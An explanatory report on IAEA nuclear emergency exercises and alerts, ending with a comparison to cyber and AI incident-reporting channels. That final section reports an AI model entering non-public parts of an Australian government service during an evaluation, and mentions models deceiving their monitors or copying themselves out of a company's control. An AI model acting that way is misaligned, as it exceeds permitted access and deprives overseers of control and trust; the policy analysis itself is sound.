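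States choose their level of participation. At level A, their contact points receive the messages, confirm receipt and practise advising their citizens and businesses. At level B, they also test part of their own emergency response and evaluate it against common objectives. Of the 58 states that joined Morocco's exercise, 34 registered for level A and 24 for level B. The participant count the IAEA announces after each exercise therefore includes many countries that did little more than read and acknowledge messages.

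The organisers kept the starting hour secret in 2013 so that states could measure how quickly they activated their emergency centres. But everyone knew the date, and the IAEA tested the communication links the day before. As with the 14-day windows in ConvEx-1, offices could check their equipment beforehand.

Late changes to the scenario can make an exercise harder to evaluate. In the days before the exercise, Moroccan authorities asked the French weather service to change the scenario. The controllers' guide had the radioactive cloud moving north-east from Tangier, but the map that players found on USIE had it moving north-west from Ceuta, a Spanish city further along the coast. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which needs to know which airspace is dangerous, objected strongly. If players warn pilots about the wrong area after such a change, an evaluator can't easily tell whether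 the players or the organisers made the mistake.

### The seven exercises

| Exercise | Scenario | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravelines, France, 2001 | Emergency at a nuclear power plant | 2 days | — |
| Cernavodă, Romania, 2005 | Accident at a nuclear power plant | 2 days | 61 states, 7 organisations |
| Laguna Verde, Mexico, 2008 | Fire and severe accident at a nuclear power plant | 43 hours | 75 states, 10 organisations |
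| Tangier and Marrakesh, Morocco, 2013 | Two bombs containing radioactive material | 25 hours | 58 states besides Morocco, 9 organisations |
| Hungary, 2017 | — | — | — |
| Barakah, United Arab Emirates, 2021 | Emergencies at a nuclear power plant | 36 hours | 76 or 77 states, 12 organisations |
| Cernavodă, Romania, 2025 | Severe accident at a nuclear power plant, with security threats | 36 hours | More than 75 states, 10 organisations |

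Romania's nuclear regulator calls the 2005 exercise the first ConvEx-3, but the IAEA starts the series with the one at Gravelines. According to the IAEA (2005), the working group that prepared the 2005 exercise included Romania's neighbours.

*43-hour Global Drill* (Martincic and Obrentz, 2008) describes the simulated accident in the 2008 exercise. At five in the morning, a fire in a pump room forced the operator to reduce the reactor's power. The plant's condition got worse, Mexico reported a "site area emergency", and messages about casualties followed. Almost two dozen IAEA staff were soon at work in Vienna. The accident had actual consequences for a few countries and potential consequences for some, but for many it affected only public perception. This mixture is realistic, since in a real accident most governments would have to deal with public worry even though no plume reached their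 country.

The number of participating states has hardly grown since then, and it dipped in 2013. That year's Moroccan scenario may have attracted fewer states because it was less relevant to them. Slovenia's evaluators wrote that a distant radiological event was less useful to them than a large reactor accident, and suggested a nuclear power plant scenario for the next exercise. Timing matters too. Luxembourg and Hungary had each held a large national exercise in 2013, and their nuclear authorities could not persuade other ministries to join a second.

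The exercises are also short. The IAEA (2025) describes ConvEx-3 as a test of the response to an emergency "over several days", but none of the exercises in the table with a stated length in hours lasted two full days. The IAEA had announced 48 hours for Laguna Verde, but the exercise ended after 43. During the Fukushima accident, the IEC worked in full response mode for 54 days. A ConvEx-3 can therefore test the alarm, the first reports and one or two shift changes, but not what happens when the experienced staff are exhausted and the reserve is running out.

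### Two bombs in Morocco

In 2005, the competent authorities asked for more varied and imaginative scenarios, including malicious acts. Morocco's exercise was the first ConvEx-3 to begin with a malicious act.

In the exercise scenario, a bomb explodes at 07:00 local time (UTC) on 20 November 2013 in the Moroccan port of Tangier Med, where hundreds of people are waiting for ferries to Spain. The bomb contains 20 kilograms of explosive and radioactive caesium. The blast kills 38 people, injures 420 and contaminates the port. Some first responders carry radiation alarms, which go off. Investigators learn that thieves stole highly radioactive sources from a country in the Sahel a few months earlier, and a terrorist group claims responsibility.

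Several events in the scenario force other countries to get involved. Six possibly contaminated ships sail without permission for ports in Chile, Egypt, Greece, Iceland, Portugal and Tunisia. Foreigners are among the casualties. The terrorists threaten to strike other cities, and an aerial survey finds unusual radiation over the old city of Marrakesh. About 13 and a half hours after the first explosion, a second bomb kills six people there while ground teams are trying to secure the area.

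### How long the reports took

Morocco submitted its first report form on USIE at 08:20, 80 minutes after the explosion; the script had allowed 60. The IEC published the form at 08:46, so foreign governments had an official report 106 minutes after the explosion. In the scenario, international media were showing pictures of the port within minutes of the explosion.

Morocco sent four such forms during the exercise:

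| Subject | Time the information referred to | Submitted | Published | Time at the IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Tangier | 07:20 | 08:20 | 08:46 | 26 minutes |
| Caesium confirmed, number of casualties | 08:00 | 10:01 | 10:40 | 39 minutes |
| Radioactive selenium found in Marrakesh | 20:15 | 20:39 | 21:00 | 21 minutes |
| Explosion in Marrakesh | 20:40 | 20:58 | 21:13 | 15 minutes |

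The IEC caused the smaller part of the morning delay. The information in the second report was two hours old when Morocco submitted it, and two hours and 40 minutes old when other governments could read it. By the evening both Morocco and the IEC were much faster, and the news of the second explosion was 33 minutes old when the IEC published it. One likely reason is that by then the officials were at their desks and had settled who would write and approve a report.

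But Morocco sent most of its information to Vienna by email. The IEC published 13 of the emailed documents on USIE in their original form, after delays of 12 to 206 minutes. The median delay was 133 minutes, more than five times as long as for the forms. Seven of the 13 took longer than the two hours that the current manual allows the IEC to pass on a report of a General Emergency.

The most worrying delay concerned the terrorists' threat of further attacks. The IEC received Morocco's email about it at 16:16 and published it at 18:29. The bomb in Marrakesh was due to explode at about 20:30, so foreign governments still had two hours to warn their citizens there. If the script had set the explosion two hours earlier, they would have read the warning at about the time the bomb went off.

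The comparison between forms and emails is not entirely fair. Four forms are a very small sample, and they contained short, urgent news, while some of the emailed documents were long or needed translation. A press release that arrived in French at 02:17 appeared in English at 05:15, and the French original followed 28 minutes later. Three emailed documents took 20 minutes or less, so email does not have to be slow. Five of the seven slowest documents arrived between midnight and 03:00, when the IEC seems to have published radiation measurements first and left situation reports and press releases for later. That order was sensible, but the night shift has more sorting to do with emails than with forms, where the subject is already entered in the fields.

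The IEC received another 25 emailed items that it did not publish in their original form, although some overlapped with documents it did publish. It considered them for its own summaries or passed information directly to the countries concerned. Some, such as a message telling Belarus about four injured citizens, mattered to only one government. But one item, at 17:24, confirmed radiation in the old city of Marrakesh, and Morocco's report form on the discovery did not reach the IEC until 20:39. Until then, a foreign specialist had to rely on whatever the IEC's summaries contained.

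### An overwhelmed office in Rabat

Morocco used email largely because one small team had too much to do. Its Communication and International Cooperation Cell had to notify the IAEA, send updates, request foreign help, answer the IAEA's questions and arrange video conferences. It also had to keep foreign embassies in Morocco and Morocco's own embassies abroad informed. Messages had to be translated, reviewed and approved before they could go out. The Moroccan evaluators reported that the cell was overwhelmed at times.

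Communication worked better inside the country. Three emergency centres, one for national decisions, one at the port and one for technical assessment, shared a web-based log of their actions. The cell that handled international communication was not properly connected to the log. The evaluators recommended connecting the cell and assigning some of its staff specifically to USIE. Both changes are small, and the second would probably have helped most, because someone whose only job is to send reports can't put them off to answer an embassy.

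The IAEA had a similar problem in Vienna. It had no good system for tracking questions from member states, so it answered some and missed others. Its staff were also using their new procedure for assessment and prognosis in earnest for the first time. They produced the assessments, but were delayed by waiting for data and for approval to release them. Most of the countries that answered a question on this had based their protective actions on the IAEA's assessment, so a late assessment could have delayed their decisions.

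### What reached the other participants

The alert reached the French foreign ministry, France's warning point, as intended, and the ministry passed it to the nuclear regulator. French officials then went long periods without information and had too few technical details to understand what was happening. They wrote that in a real emergency they would have struggled to advise French citizens in Morocco. Japan made the same complaint about the early stage but concluded that officials should expect to know little at first and prepare to act anyway. Most countries that answered the evaluators' question said they would wait no more than six hours for official information before acting on whatever they had.

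Jamaica's contact points received no messages and could not get into USIE, although the country had submitted their details beforehand. The only message to reach Jamaica came through its permanent mission in Geneva. The disaster office continued the exercise by email and discovered, among other things, that Jamaica had no national plan for such an emergency. Ethiopia acknowledged its alerts on time but had unreliable fax machines and an internet connection that sometimes failed. In Hungary, notifications did not arrive in the emergency mailbox, probably because of a wrong setting in USIE.

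ConvEx-1 should find these faults with less effort. A full exercise also tests how well organisations work together. After the six ships left Tangier, the World Health Organization tried to activate a joint working group on air and sea transport, but nothing happened. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later said that it would have welcomed activating the group if a request had come far earlier. By the time one came, ICAO was withdrawing from the exercise for lack of staff. A joint group is of little use if its members do not know who may activate it.

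Europol, the European Union's police agency, wanted to assess the terrorist threat to Europe. It could receive information from Morocco, but the law barred it from sharing non-public information with Morocco or the IAEA because it had no cooperation agreement with either. If Europol had learned where the terrorists planned to strike next, it could not have told the IAEA directly. More practice with report forms would not have removed this legal barrier. Europol recommended a formal arrangement with the IAEA, which governments can only conclude when no emergency is under way.

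In the exercise, Belarus and India offered medical help 19 minutes after the IEC faxed a request for assistance to all contact points, but NATO's disaster centre cautioned that real offers take much longer.

### A disaster below the treaty's threshold

In the scenario, two bombs killed 44 people and spread radioactive material through a port opposite Spain, and contaminated ships might have been heading for six countries. The IAEA concluded that this did not meet the threshold for notification under the Early Notification Convention, so the treaty did not require Morocco to tell anyone.

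This is probably because a bomb of this size would leave most of its contamination nearby. Contaminated ships and travellers can carry some of it abroad, but it is doubtful that this counts as the cross-border release the treaty requires.

In Morocco's own script, by contrast, the foreign ministry notified neighbouring states "according to the Early Notification Convention" 65 minutes after the explosion. The organisers had spent more than a year on the scenario and knew exactly how much caesium was in the bomb, yet they and the IAEA still disagreed on whether the duty to notify applied. An officer with an hour's worth of confused reports would probably not have been able to settle the question. The disagreement made no practical difference, because the IAEA's safety standards and manual call for reports of such emergencies anyway, and Morocco sent them.

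### What had improved since 2005 and 2008

The IAEA found that governments exchanged information better than in the two previous exercises, despite the delays. International organisations had also made substantial progress in coordinating what they told the public, which the IAEA attributed to the experience of Fukushima and a revised Joint Plan. The agency issued six public statements on a mock website and shared them with its partners. But no real journalists took part, so press officers had an easier job than in a real emergency, when they could face hostile questions.

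The IAEA found little or no improvement in how neighbouring countries consulted each other about protective actions. Only nine countries answered the evaluators' questions on the subject. One had contacted its neighbours, and three had some information about what other countries were doing.

Governments listed different advice for their citizens in Morocco. Bulgaria listed staying indoors, Slovenia evacuation, and Hungary both, though each may have been right for a particular place and time.

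A scenario in Morocco was a weak test of this problem, since most participants were far away and had no common border to protect. French officials thought the scenario gave them no occasion to talk with their neighbours. Still, the IAEA had seen the same problem in two exercises that simulated reactor accidents. It recommended that neighbouring states write procedures in advance for sharing information and consulting each other.

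### Participants grade themselves

Most of these findings come from the organisations they concern. In 2013, each participant at level B appointed its own chief evaluator, who graded objectives such as information exchange and public communication as excellent, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In Morocco, the committee that prepared and ran the exercise also evaluated it. The lead evaluator, who combined the results, was Rafael Martincic of the IEC. He had also led the preparation and evaluation of the 2008 exercise, according to Scoop's *Nuclear accident drill in Mexico hailed a 'success' by UN agency* (2008).

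The grades were high, but nine of the 26 evaluations the IAEA received did not grade the objectives. The other 17 could have contained up to 102 grades on the six common objectives, and only five grades were unsatisfactory. In evaluating itself, the IEC described its communication with member states as satisfactory. It acknowledged that some information was "considerably delayed" and that some countries might have experienced the communication differently, but an outside evaluator might have given the delays more prominence.

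Besides Morocco, 17 states returned an evaluation, fewer than a third of those that took part. Ten of the 24 states at level B, including the United States, did not send one, although the IAEA expected it at that level. States whose exercise went badly may have been less likely to send an evaluation, but lack of time is an equally plausible explanation.

Self-evaluation has some value. Jamaica described its failure in detail, and Hungary listed 13 separate faults, including a request sent to the wrong fax number. People inside an organisation also know where to look for faults, but they are less reliable judges of how serious a fault is, particularly when their own managers will read the report. The World Health Organization brought in an independent chief evaluator and recommended doing so again. Neighbouring countries could also exchange evaluators, which would cost little and let each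 see closely how the other would warn it.

The times in the IAEA's tables are the strongest evidence from 2013 because, unlike the IEC's grading of its own performance, they do not depend on anyone's opinion. One report, for example, spent 206 minutes in Vienna.

### Hungary, Barakah and the return to Cernavodă

Hungary hosted the next exercise in 2017. It had prepared thoroughly for its part in the 2013 exercise, with two shifts of players and with evaluators who were independent of the players.

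The 2021 exercise took place in October at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. Reports differ on how many countries took part. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia takes part in IAEA’s nuclear emergency drill* (2021) gives 76, and Virgin Radio Dubai's *Simulated emergency exercise at Barakah nuclear plant completed* gives 77. The headline of The National's *Emergency drill involving 170 countries concludes at Barakah nuclear power plant* (2021) gives more than twice as many, perhaps because it counts nearly every member of the IAEA. The figures of 76 and 77 are much closer to those for the other exercises.

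The organisers used a social media simulator throughout, which recreated some of the public pressure that was missing in Morocco. The Emirati emergency authority judged the exercise largely successful, but it was assessing its own country's exercise, so response times like those from 2013 would be more convincing.

In June 2025 the series returned to Cernavodă, Romania's only nuclear power plant, about 160 kilometres east of Bucharest. The plant's operator and the national regulator wrote the scenario, a severe accident with a significant release. Players had to simulate evacuations and the distribution of iodine tablets, and decide on restrictions on food and trade. The organisers also added cyber and physical security threats, following a 2013 recommendation to include security more often. These threats make the exercise harder because an operator who suspects an intruder in the computer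 system cannot be sure that the instruments are right.

Neighbouring Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures, aiming for a consistent response on both sides of the border, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). This was the most important change, on a task where the IAEA had seen little progress by 2013. The announcement does not report how well the coordination worked, such as how long the countries took to agree or whether their instructions matched. Expert teams from seven countries also practised measuring radiation from the air and on the ground.

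The IAEA promised a final report in time for a conference in Riyadh that December. PreventionWeb's *Strengthening global nuclear emergency preparedness* also mentions a technical meeting where participants would share lessons and agree on improvements. The closing-day announcement called the exercise a success before the agency had collected participants' feedback.

The NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, set out to survey which protective measures governments outside Romania adopted or recommended, which could produce better evidence. In 2013 only eight countries supplied such a list. A fuller survey that included the time of each decision could show whether people on two sides of a border received the same advice and, if not, how long the difference would have lasted before their governments noticed.

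## How the system has been used in real events

A government that hosts a ConvEx exercise agrees long in advance to report the simulated accident and loses nothing by doing so, whereas reporting a real one may hurt its food exports, tourism and chances of re-election. During a war, a report may also give the enemy useful information. Some governments have kept quiet about real accidents. In 2017 monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no government has admitted releasing, and in 2019 Russia disclosed little about a deadly explosion near the village of Nyonoksa. Most of the IEC's work is much less contentious.

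### The ordinary load

The centre recorded 3,065 events between 2005 and 2019, about four a week, according to the IAEA. It counts any event that involves radiation or might involve it, so an earthquake near a nuclear plant can go on the list even if the plant is undamaged. The centre took action on 486 of these events, about one in six. In 124 cases it offered its "good offices", meaning help that a state is free to decline.

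| Period | Events recorded | Events with a response | Offers of good offices | Assistance missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 170 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| 2011 | 105 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2013 | 219 | 51 | 18 | 2 |
| 2018 | 313 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 245 | 56 | 4 | 3 |
| 2005–2019, total | 3,065 | 486 | 124 | 22 |

The average of 32 responses a year is lower than the 40 given in the IAEA's brochure from around 2020, but the last two years were well above both. The number of events is a poor measure of workload, because it was lowest in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident.

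Many of the offers follow natural disasters. In 2013, ten of the 18 came after earthquakes and tsunamis, according to the IAEA. The missions often concern a single patient. In 2018 the IAEA arranged medical advice for South Africa about a patient who had received too much radiation, and in 2022 it drew on French specialists to help a patient in Peru with severe skin lesions after a radiology procedure. Governments with an injured patient gain by asking for help, so these cases are weak evidence of how they would behave if a report could harm them.

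The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) counts 178 events in 2024, combining those the agency heard about from competent authorities, earthquake alerts and the media. USIE postings give a rough idea of the share that states reported officially. From July 2024 to June 2025, states used USIE to tell other users about 35 events, according to the IAEA. The two periods overlap by only six months, and states may have reported other events to the agency alone. But 35 is about a fifth of 178, so the centre may well learn of most events without a report that other governments can read.

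### Ukraine: a willing regulator loses contact with its plants

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the IAEA set up a multilingual team that worked around the clock. It kept in touch with Ukraine's nuclear regulator and field teams in the country, and assessed any development that might affect safety. The regulator gathered information from the plants and sent it to the IAEA, which passed it on to governments and the public.

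These reports could be detailed. In mid-March 2022 the regulator reported that eight of Ukraine's 15 reactors were operating, listed them by plant and said radiation levels were normal, according to the news article *U.N. nuclear agency on alert as Chernobyl hit by war*. Ukraine had good reason to report, because it wanted other governments to know what was happening at its plants and could blame Russia for the danger. The war has therefore tested the system's ability to work under extreme conditions much more than Ukraine's willingness to use it.

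Communication was weakest between the Ukrainian regulator and the plants. Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhya, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, on 4 March 2022. Two days later the regulator told the IAEA that the phone lines, email and fax to the plant had stopped working, leaving only a poor mobile connection. At Chernobyl, which Russian forces also occupied, Ukrainian specialists were working under Russian supervision without enough rest, and the IAEA was not receiving remote data from its monitoring equipment.

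The regulator could still send a report, and the IEC could still confirm that the report was genuine, but it could contain nothing newer than the regulator's last contact with the plant. A backup fax machine in Kyiv or a second USIE account would not have solved this problem. The ConvEx drills concentrate on the links between capitals and Vienna. A government that wants to be sure of reporting an accident also has to test the line from its regulator to each control room, and decide who will report if an enemy controls the site.

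The IAEA eventually sent its own staff, who have been at Zaporizhzhya since September 2022 and were at all five of Ukraine's nuclear sites, including Chernobyl, throughout 2024. In its public updates, the IAEA usually distinguishes what its staff observed from what others told them. On 2 August 2025, for instance, the team at Zaporizhzhya heard explosions and saw smoke, and the plant said that shelling and drones had struck one of its auxiliary facilities. Most readers of a report posted on USIE have no such way to tell direct observations from secondhand claims.

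But these observers depend on the cooperation of both armies. In December 2024 a drone severely damaged an IAEA vehicle during a change of staff at Zaporizhzhya. In February 2025 fighting forced the agency to cancel another change, although both sides had promised in writing that it could go ahead safely. The observers may also reach the scene of an incident late. After an alleged drone attack near the plant's cooling pond on a Friday in June 2025, they did not see the burnt grass until the following Monday.

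The war has also taken up a lot of the centre's time. Director General Rafael Grossi told the competent authorities in 2022 that the framework of the two treaties was "being tested like never before", according to the IAEA. More than two years into the war, between July 2024 and June 2025, over 220 posts about Ukraine appeared on USIE, more than four a week. In 2022 the centre held two reduced-scale internal exercises in full response mode instead of the usual four full-scale ones. That was reasonable, since many responders were getting real practice, but a team that handles one war for years may get less practice with the first hour of an ordinary reactor accident.

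### Iran: answers in 2025, silence in 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities early on 13 June 2025. That day, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had been in permanent contact with Iran's nuclear regulator to find out the condition of the facilities. On 22 June, hours after American air strikes, the agency confirmed that they had hit Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. Five days later it reported that radiation in the Gulf region was still normal, citing measurements from a 48-country network that reports through the radiation map IRMIS.

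The alert system worked fairly well in those two weeks, although Iran, under attack, had reason to be careful about what it disclosed. Relations then deteriorated, and on 2 July Iranian state television reported that the president had signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IEC began operating with a dedicated team, but on 2 March the IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that Iran's regulator had not responded to the centre's attempts to reach it. Grossi called this contact an "indispensable channel of communication" and said he hoped to restore it soon. The agency relied on a regional monitoring network, which had found no unusual radiation in the countries bordering Iran.

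The agency also had no indication of damage to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the Tehran research reactor or other fuel facilities. This did not confirm that they were undamaged, because the people best placed to know were not answering.

The reason for the regulator's silence is unclear. Grossi mentioned that the conflict had limited communications, so the staff may have had no working line, or they may have been sheltering from air strikes. Iran also had a military reason not to answer, because a detailed account of which buildings had survived would have shown the attackers where to strike next, and Iranian officials could not be sure that a confidential report would stay confidential. The suspension of cooperation is a third possible explanation, and a duty officer in Vienna could not distinguish between the three from the silence alone.

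That September, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) said the country's regulatory framework and emergency response had continued to function effectively during the attacks. This may be true inside Iran, where the regulator could have inspected plants and advised local authorities while refusing, or being unable, to talk to the IAEA. But a regulator that cannot be reached is of little use to Kuwait or Qatar in the first hours of a release, however well it works at home. The Early Notification Convention requires contact points to be available continuously, whether or not anything has leaked.

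The conflict also reached the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, the setting of the 2021 ConvEx-3. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation there, and the plant needed backup power from its diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was injured, according to the IAEA (2026). Grossi visited within about three weeks and said that the staff on shift had responded well, as the IAEA had trained them to do. He heads the organisation that did the training, but his praise is at least about a real emergency. By then, almost a year after the June 2025 attacks on Iran, the agency still had no access to the damaged sites there.

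### Taishan: the press reports first

It was widely known that something serious had happened in Ukraine and Iran. The 2021 reports about China's Taishan plant, however, concerned a technical problem that few people outside the industry would have heard of if a journalist had not uncovered it.

On 14 June 2021, CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that supports the Taishan nuclear power plant in China, had warned the United States government about a radiation leak there. The IAEA said it had contacted its Chinese counterpart and had no indication that a radiological incident had occurred. On 16 June, China's environment ministry said that about five of the more than 60,000 fuel rods in one reactor had damaged casings. Radioactive gas had entered the reactor's cooling water, but the ministry said none had leaked into the environment.

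If this account is right, China had no duty to notify anyone under the Early Notification Convention. Fuel rods sometimes leak in normal operation, and the water circuit around them is partly meant to contain what escapes. Chinese officials may simply have thought the problem was too small to report, rather than trying to hide it. An official who had passed every ConvEx drill could have made the same judgement.

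But people in Hong Kong, about 130 kilometres away, had to wait two days to learn what had gone wrong. A short voluntary report on USIE, sent when the plant discovered the damage, would have let the IAEA explain it to the first journalist who asked, instead of saying that it had asked China for an explanation. When deciding whether to send such a report, an official has to consider how the press might cover the event as well as how dangerous it is.

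In August 2021, two months after the Taishan story, the IAEA presented its report urging states to give prompt answers about events that worry the public and encouraging them to consider answering journalists' questions quickly and openly. The advice fits the Taishan case well, but the timing only suggests a connection. The IAEA does not mention Taishan in its account of the report, and work on the report may have begun earlier. The advice evidently did not settle the matter, because after a meeting of competent authorities in June 2024 the agency was still working with them on prompt reports and frequent updates about events that the public might see as emergencies.

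### What the centre can do when a state is silent

According to the IAEA's *Emergency communication to the public*, the centre follows the international news, looks for rumours and for inconsistencies with official information, and asks the state concerned for clarification. Asking is usually its first step, and doing so privately gives the government a chance to correct a false story or admit a true one before anyone accuses it of a cover-up.

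The centre can also offer its good offices. A government may find an offer of experts easier to accept than a question, because it can present accepting as careful management, but it still has to agree. Most of the 124 offers probably didn't lead to one of the 22 missions. Some missions may have followed a request instead, and many offers after earthquakes must have been unnecessary.

If the government does not reply, the IAEA can publish what others have measured, as it did for Iran in both years. This works best when the release is large and neighbouring countries have good monitors. By June 2025, 54 states were sharing radiation readings through IRMIS, fewer than a third of the IAEA's members, so some regions may have few instruments near the border. Neighbouring governments also learn little from readings before a release, when they most need to prepare.

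The two 1986 treaties do not let the IAEA compel a state to answer, or let it send inspectors to an accident site without the state's consent. The agency also cannot publish a report that the state has restricted. If a government privately confirmed a rumour to the IAEA but refused to let it tell anyone else, the agency would have to urge the government to go public while its press officers gave journalists an accurate but incomplete answer.

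IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear sites under separate safeguards agreements, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iran has such an agreement but has not given the agency reliable access. In June 2026 the IAEA had just resumed inspections at Bushehr, but had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year. Even if the notification treaty had included a right to inspect, a government at war could have delayed or refused a visit for much longer than an emergency lasts.

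### Ability and willingness

A ConvEx exercise can show whether officials are able to report an accident, but not whether their government would let them, because nobody loses money, office or a military advantage by reporting an invented accident. A state with an excellent exercise record could therefore still fail to report a real one. Iran's regulator was evidently able to communicate with the IAEA in June 2025, but that did not guarantee it would do so nine months later.

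The exercises are still useful. Many delays come from confusion, missing phone numbers or an official who is afraid to act without permission, and practice helps with all of these. It also makes delays harder to excuse, because a government whose officers have reported a simulated accident within an hour cannot easily claim after a real one that it did not know whom to call or which form to use. Officials who favour openness can use the same argument inside the government, where the decision to report will often be made.

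A practised channel should also make silence more noticeable, because other governments can tell that something is wrong when an office that always answers suddenly stops. This works only if offices normally answer, and many do not. In the IAEA's 2024 communication tests, 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed the test message, down from 51 per cent in 2023. Since most did not confirm even a test message, silence in a real event would not by itself show that a government was hiding something.

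An invented example shows how much the reply rate matters. Suppose the IEC asks about a rumoured accident, and one government in ten would want to conceal it and would never reply. If the other nine answer 95 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of failures to reply are due to concealment. If they answer only 42 per cent of the time, that share falls to 16 per cent, and a broken fax machine or an empty office is a much more likely explanation.

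In a real emergency the centre would call repeatedly and try other offices, so it should have a better chance of getting through than in a test. A state with a well-run warning point would still benefit, because its neighbours would be less likely to mistake a technical fault for a cover-up. At the present response rate, a government that wants to hide an accident could plausibly blame its silence on a technical fault.

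The IAEA could put more pressure on states to answer its questions by announcing when they don't. Grossi did this over Iran within three days of the first attacks, but he was speaking at a special meeting about a war that was already widely reported. A government with a less publicized problem can't be sure that the agency would announce its silence. If the IAEA had a fixed rule, for example to tell all competent authorities whenever a state had not answered a serious question within six hours, an official deciding whether to reply would know what to expect. Some governments would probably object to such a rule, and it would be unfair to states with unreliable phone lines unless the centre had also tried their embassies and missions.

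## Alert channels that already exist for cyber and AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of the Early Notification Convention, and no office like the IEC takes reports of dangerous AI events from around the world. Besides researchers' proposals, there is a United Nations list of cyber contacts, a few laws that require companies to report to regulators, and some recent promises between governments.

An incident from June 2026 helps in judging these channels. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The harm was apparently small, but Australia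 would have wanted to know at once that a US company's model had entered one of its government's computer systems. Under the rules of the time, probably nobody had a legal duty to tell the Australian government.

### The United Nations cyber directory

The closest digital counterpart to the IAEA's contact list is the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory. It lists officials whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident, including one that affects critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. UN expert groups recommended such a directory in 2013 and 2015, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Member states agreed to create it in 2022, and it opened in May 2024, 11 years after the first recommendation. Governments adopted the two nuclear treaties within five months of Chernobyl.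 The directory probably took longer mainly because no cyberattack had frightened governments as much as Chernobyl did.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked all member states for nominations in January 2024, and 92 had responded by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) puts the number above 120 by October 2025, a little over 60 per cent of the UN's 193 members. The IAEA's emergency platforms have users in 173 member states, but the IAEA has had decades longer to recruit them.

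The UN checks that the contacts work by sending a "ping", a test message much like the one in ConvEx-1. It planned the first for 10 June 2024. According to UNIDIR (2023), a ping test measures how long a contact takes to respond. UNIDIR also advised the directory's managers to ask states regularly for updated details. The UN does not seem to have published a response rate. In 2024, only 42 per cent of the IAEA's emergency contact points confirmed a test message. If the cyber contacts responded at the same rate, about 50 of the 120 states would answer.

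The UN also planned a simulation exercise for early 2025, with help from UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union. It was meant to show the contacts how to use the directory and to clarify their roles, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. This makes it closer to a training session than to ConvEx-3.

The directory lists contacts, but the UN, unlike the IEC, does not check and forward reports. In the Medicare case, a US official could have used the directory to find the right person in Canberra, provided Australia had named one. But a government that wanted to warn every state would have to contact more than 120 offices itself, and any state without a listed contact would hear nothing.

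A caller also can't assume that someone will answer at night. Police have a better arrangement under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty in force since 2004, which requires each party to have a contact point available at all hours. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime provides for a similar network. These contacts exist to help foreign investigators preserve evidence and find suspects. They could take an urgent call about an AI agent attacking a bank, but they may have no authority to warn other banks.

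Small states may struggle to keep up with so many channels. At a United Nations meeting on confidence-building measures, Vanuatu raised a concern about coherence, listing the directory, the cybercrime network and the existing links between national computer emergency response teams. In a small administration, the same few people presumably handle all of them. A separate AI list would add another phone number to keep up to date, so it may be better to add an AI specialist to the cyber list. UN members can discuss such changes to the directory in the Global Mechanism, their standing body on cyber security. Delegates at its opening session named the directory among the practical tools they wanted to develop, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

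However, the cyber list would not suit every AI emergency. If a model helped someone make a dangerous biological virus, the computer specialists on the list would have to contact a health ministry. If a company discovered that its model had been deceiving the staff who monitor it, there might be no cyber incident to report.

### What companies have to report

Several governments now require companies to report AI incidents, or cyber incidents that may involve AI. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

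| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not yet in practice |
| EU AI Act, article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Since August 2025 |
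| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| China, measures on reporting cyber incidents | Cyber incident above a set level of severity | Regulators, and in some cases the police | 1 to 4 hours | Since November 2025 |

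Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73's reporting rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Companies can file an incomplete report first and add details later, as states can under the nuclear treaty.

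Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 in most cases and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies have little to report under the article until the EU applies its definition of a high-risk system.

Article 55 matters more for the kind of event that could spread across borders, because it covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those that may pose a "systemic risk". It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies under it a year later. The article itself sets no number of days. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it does:

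- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a case in which someone steals a model or the model copies itself out of the company's control;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

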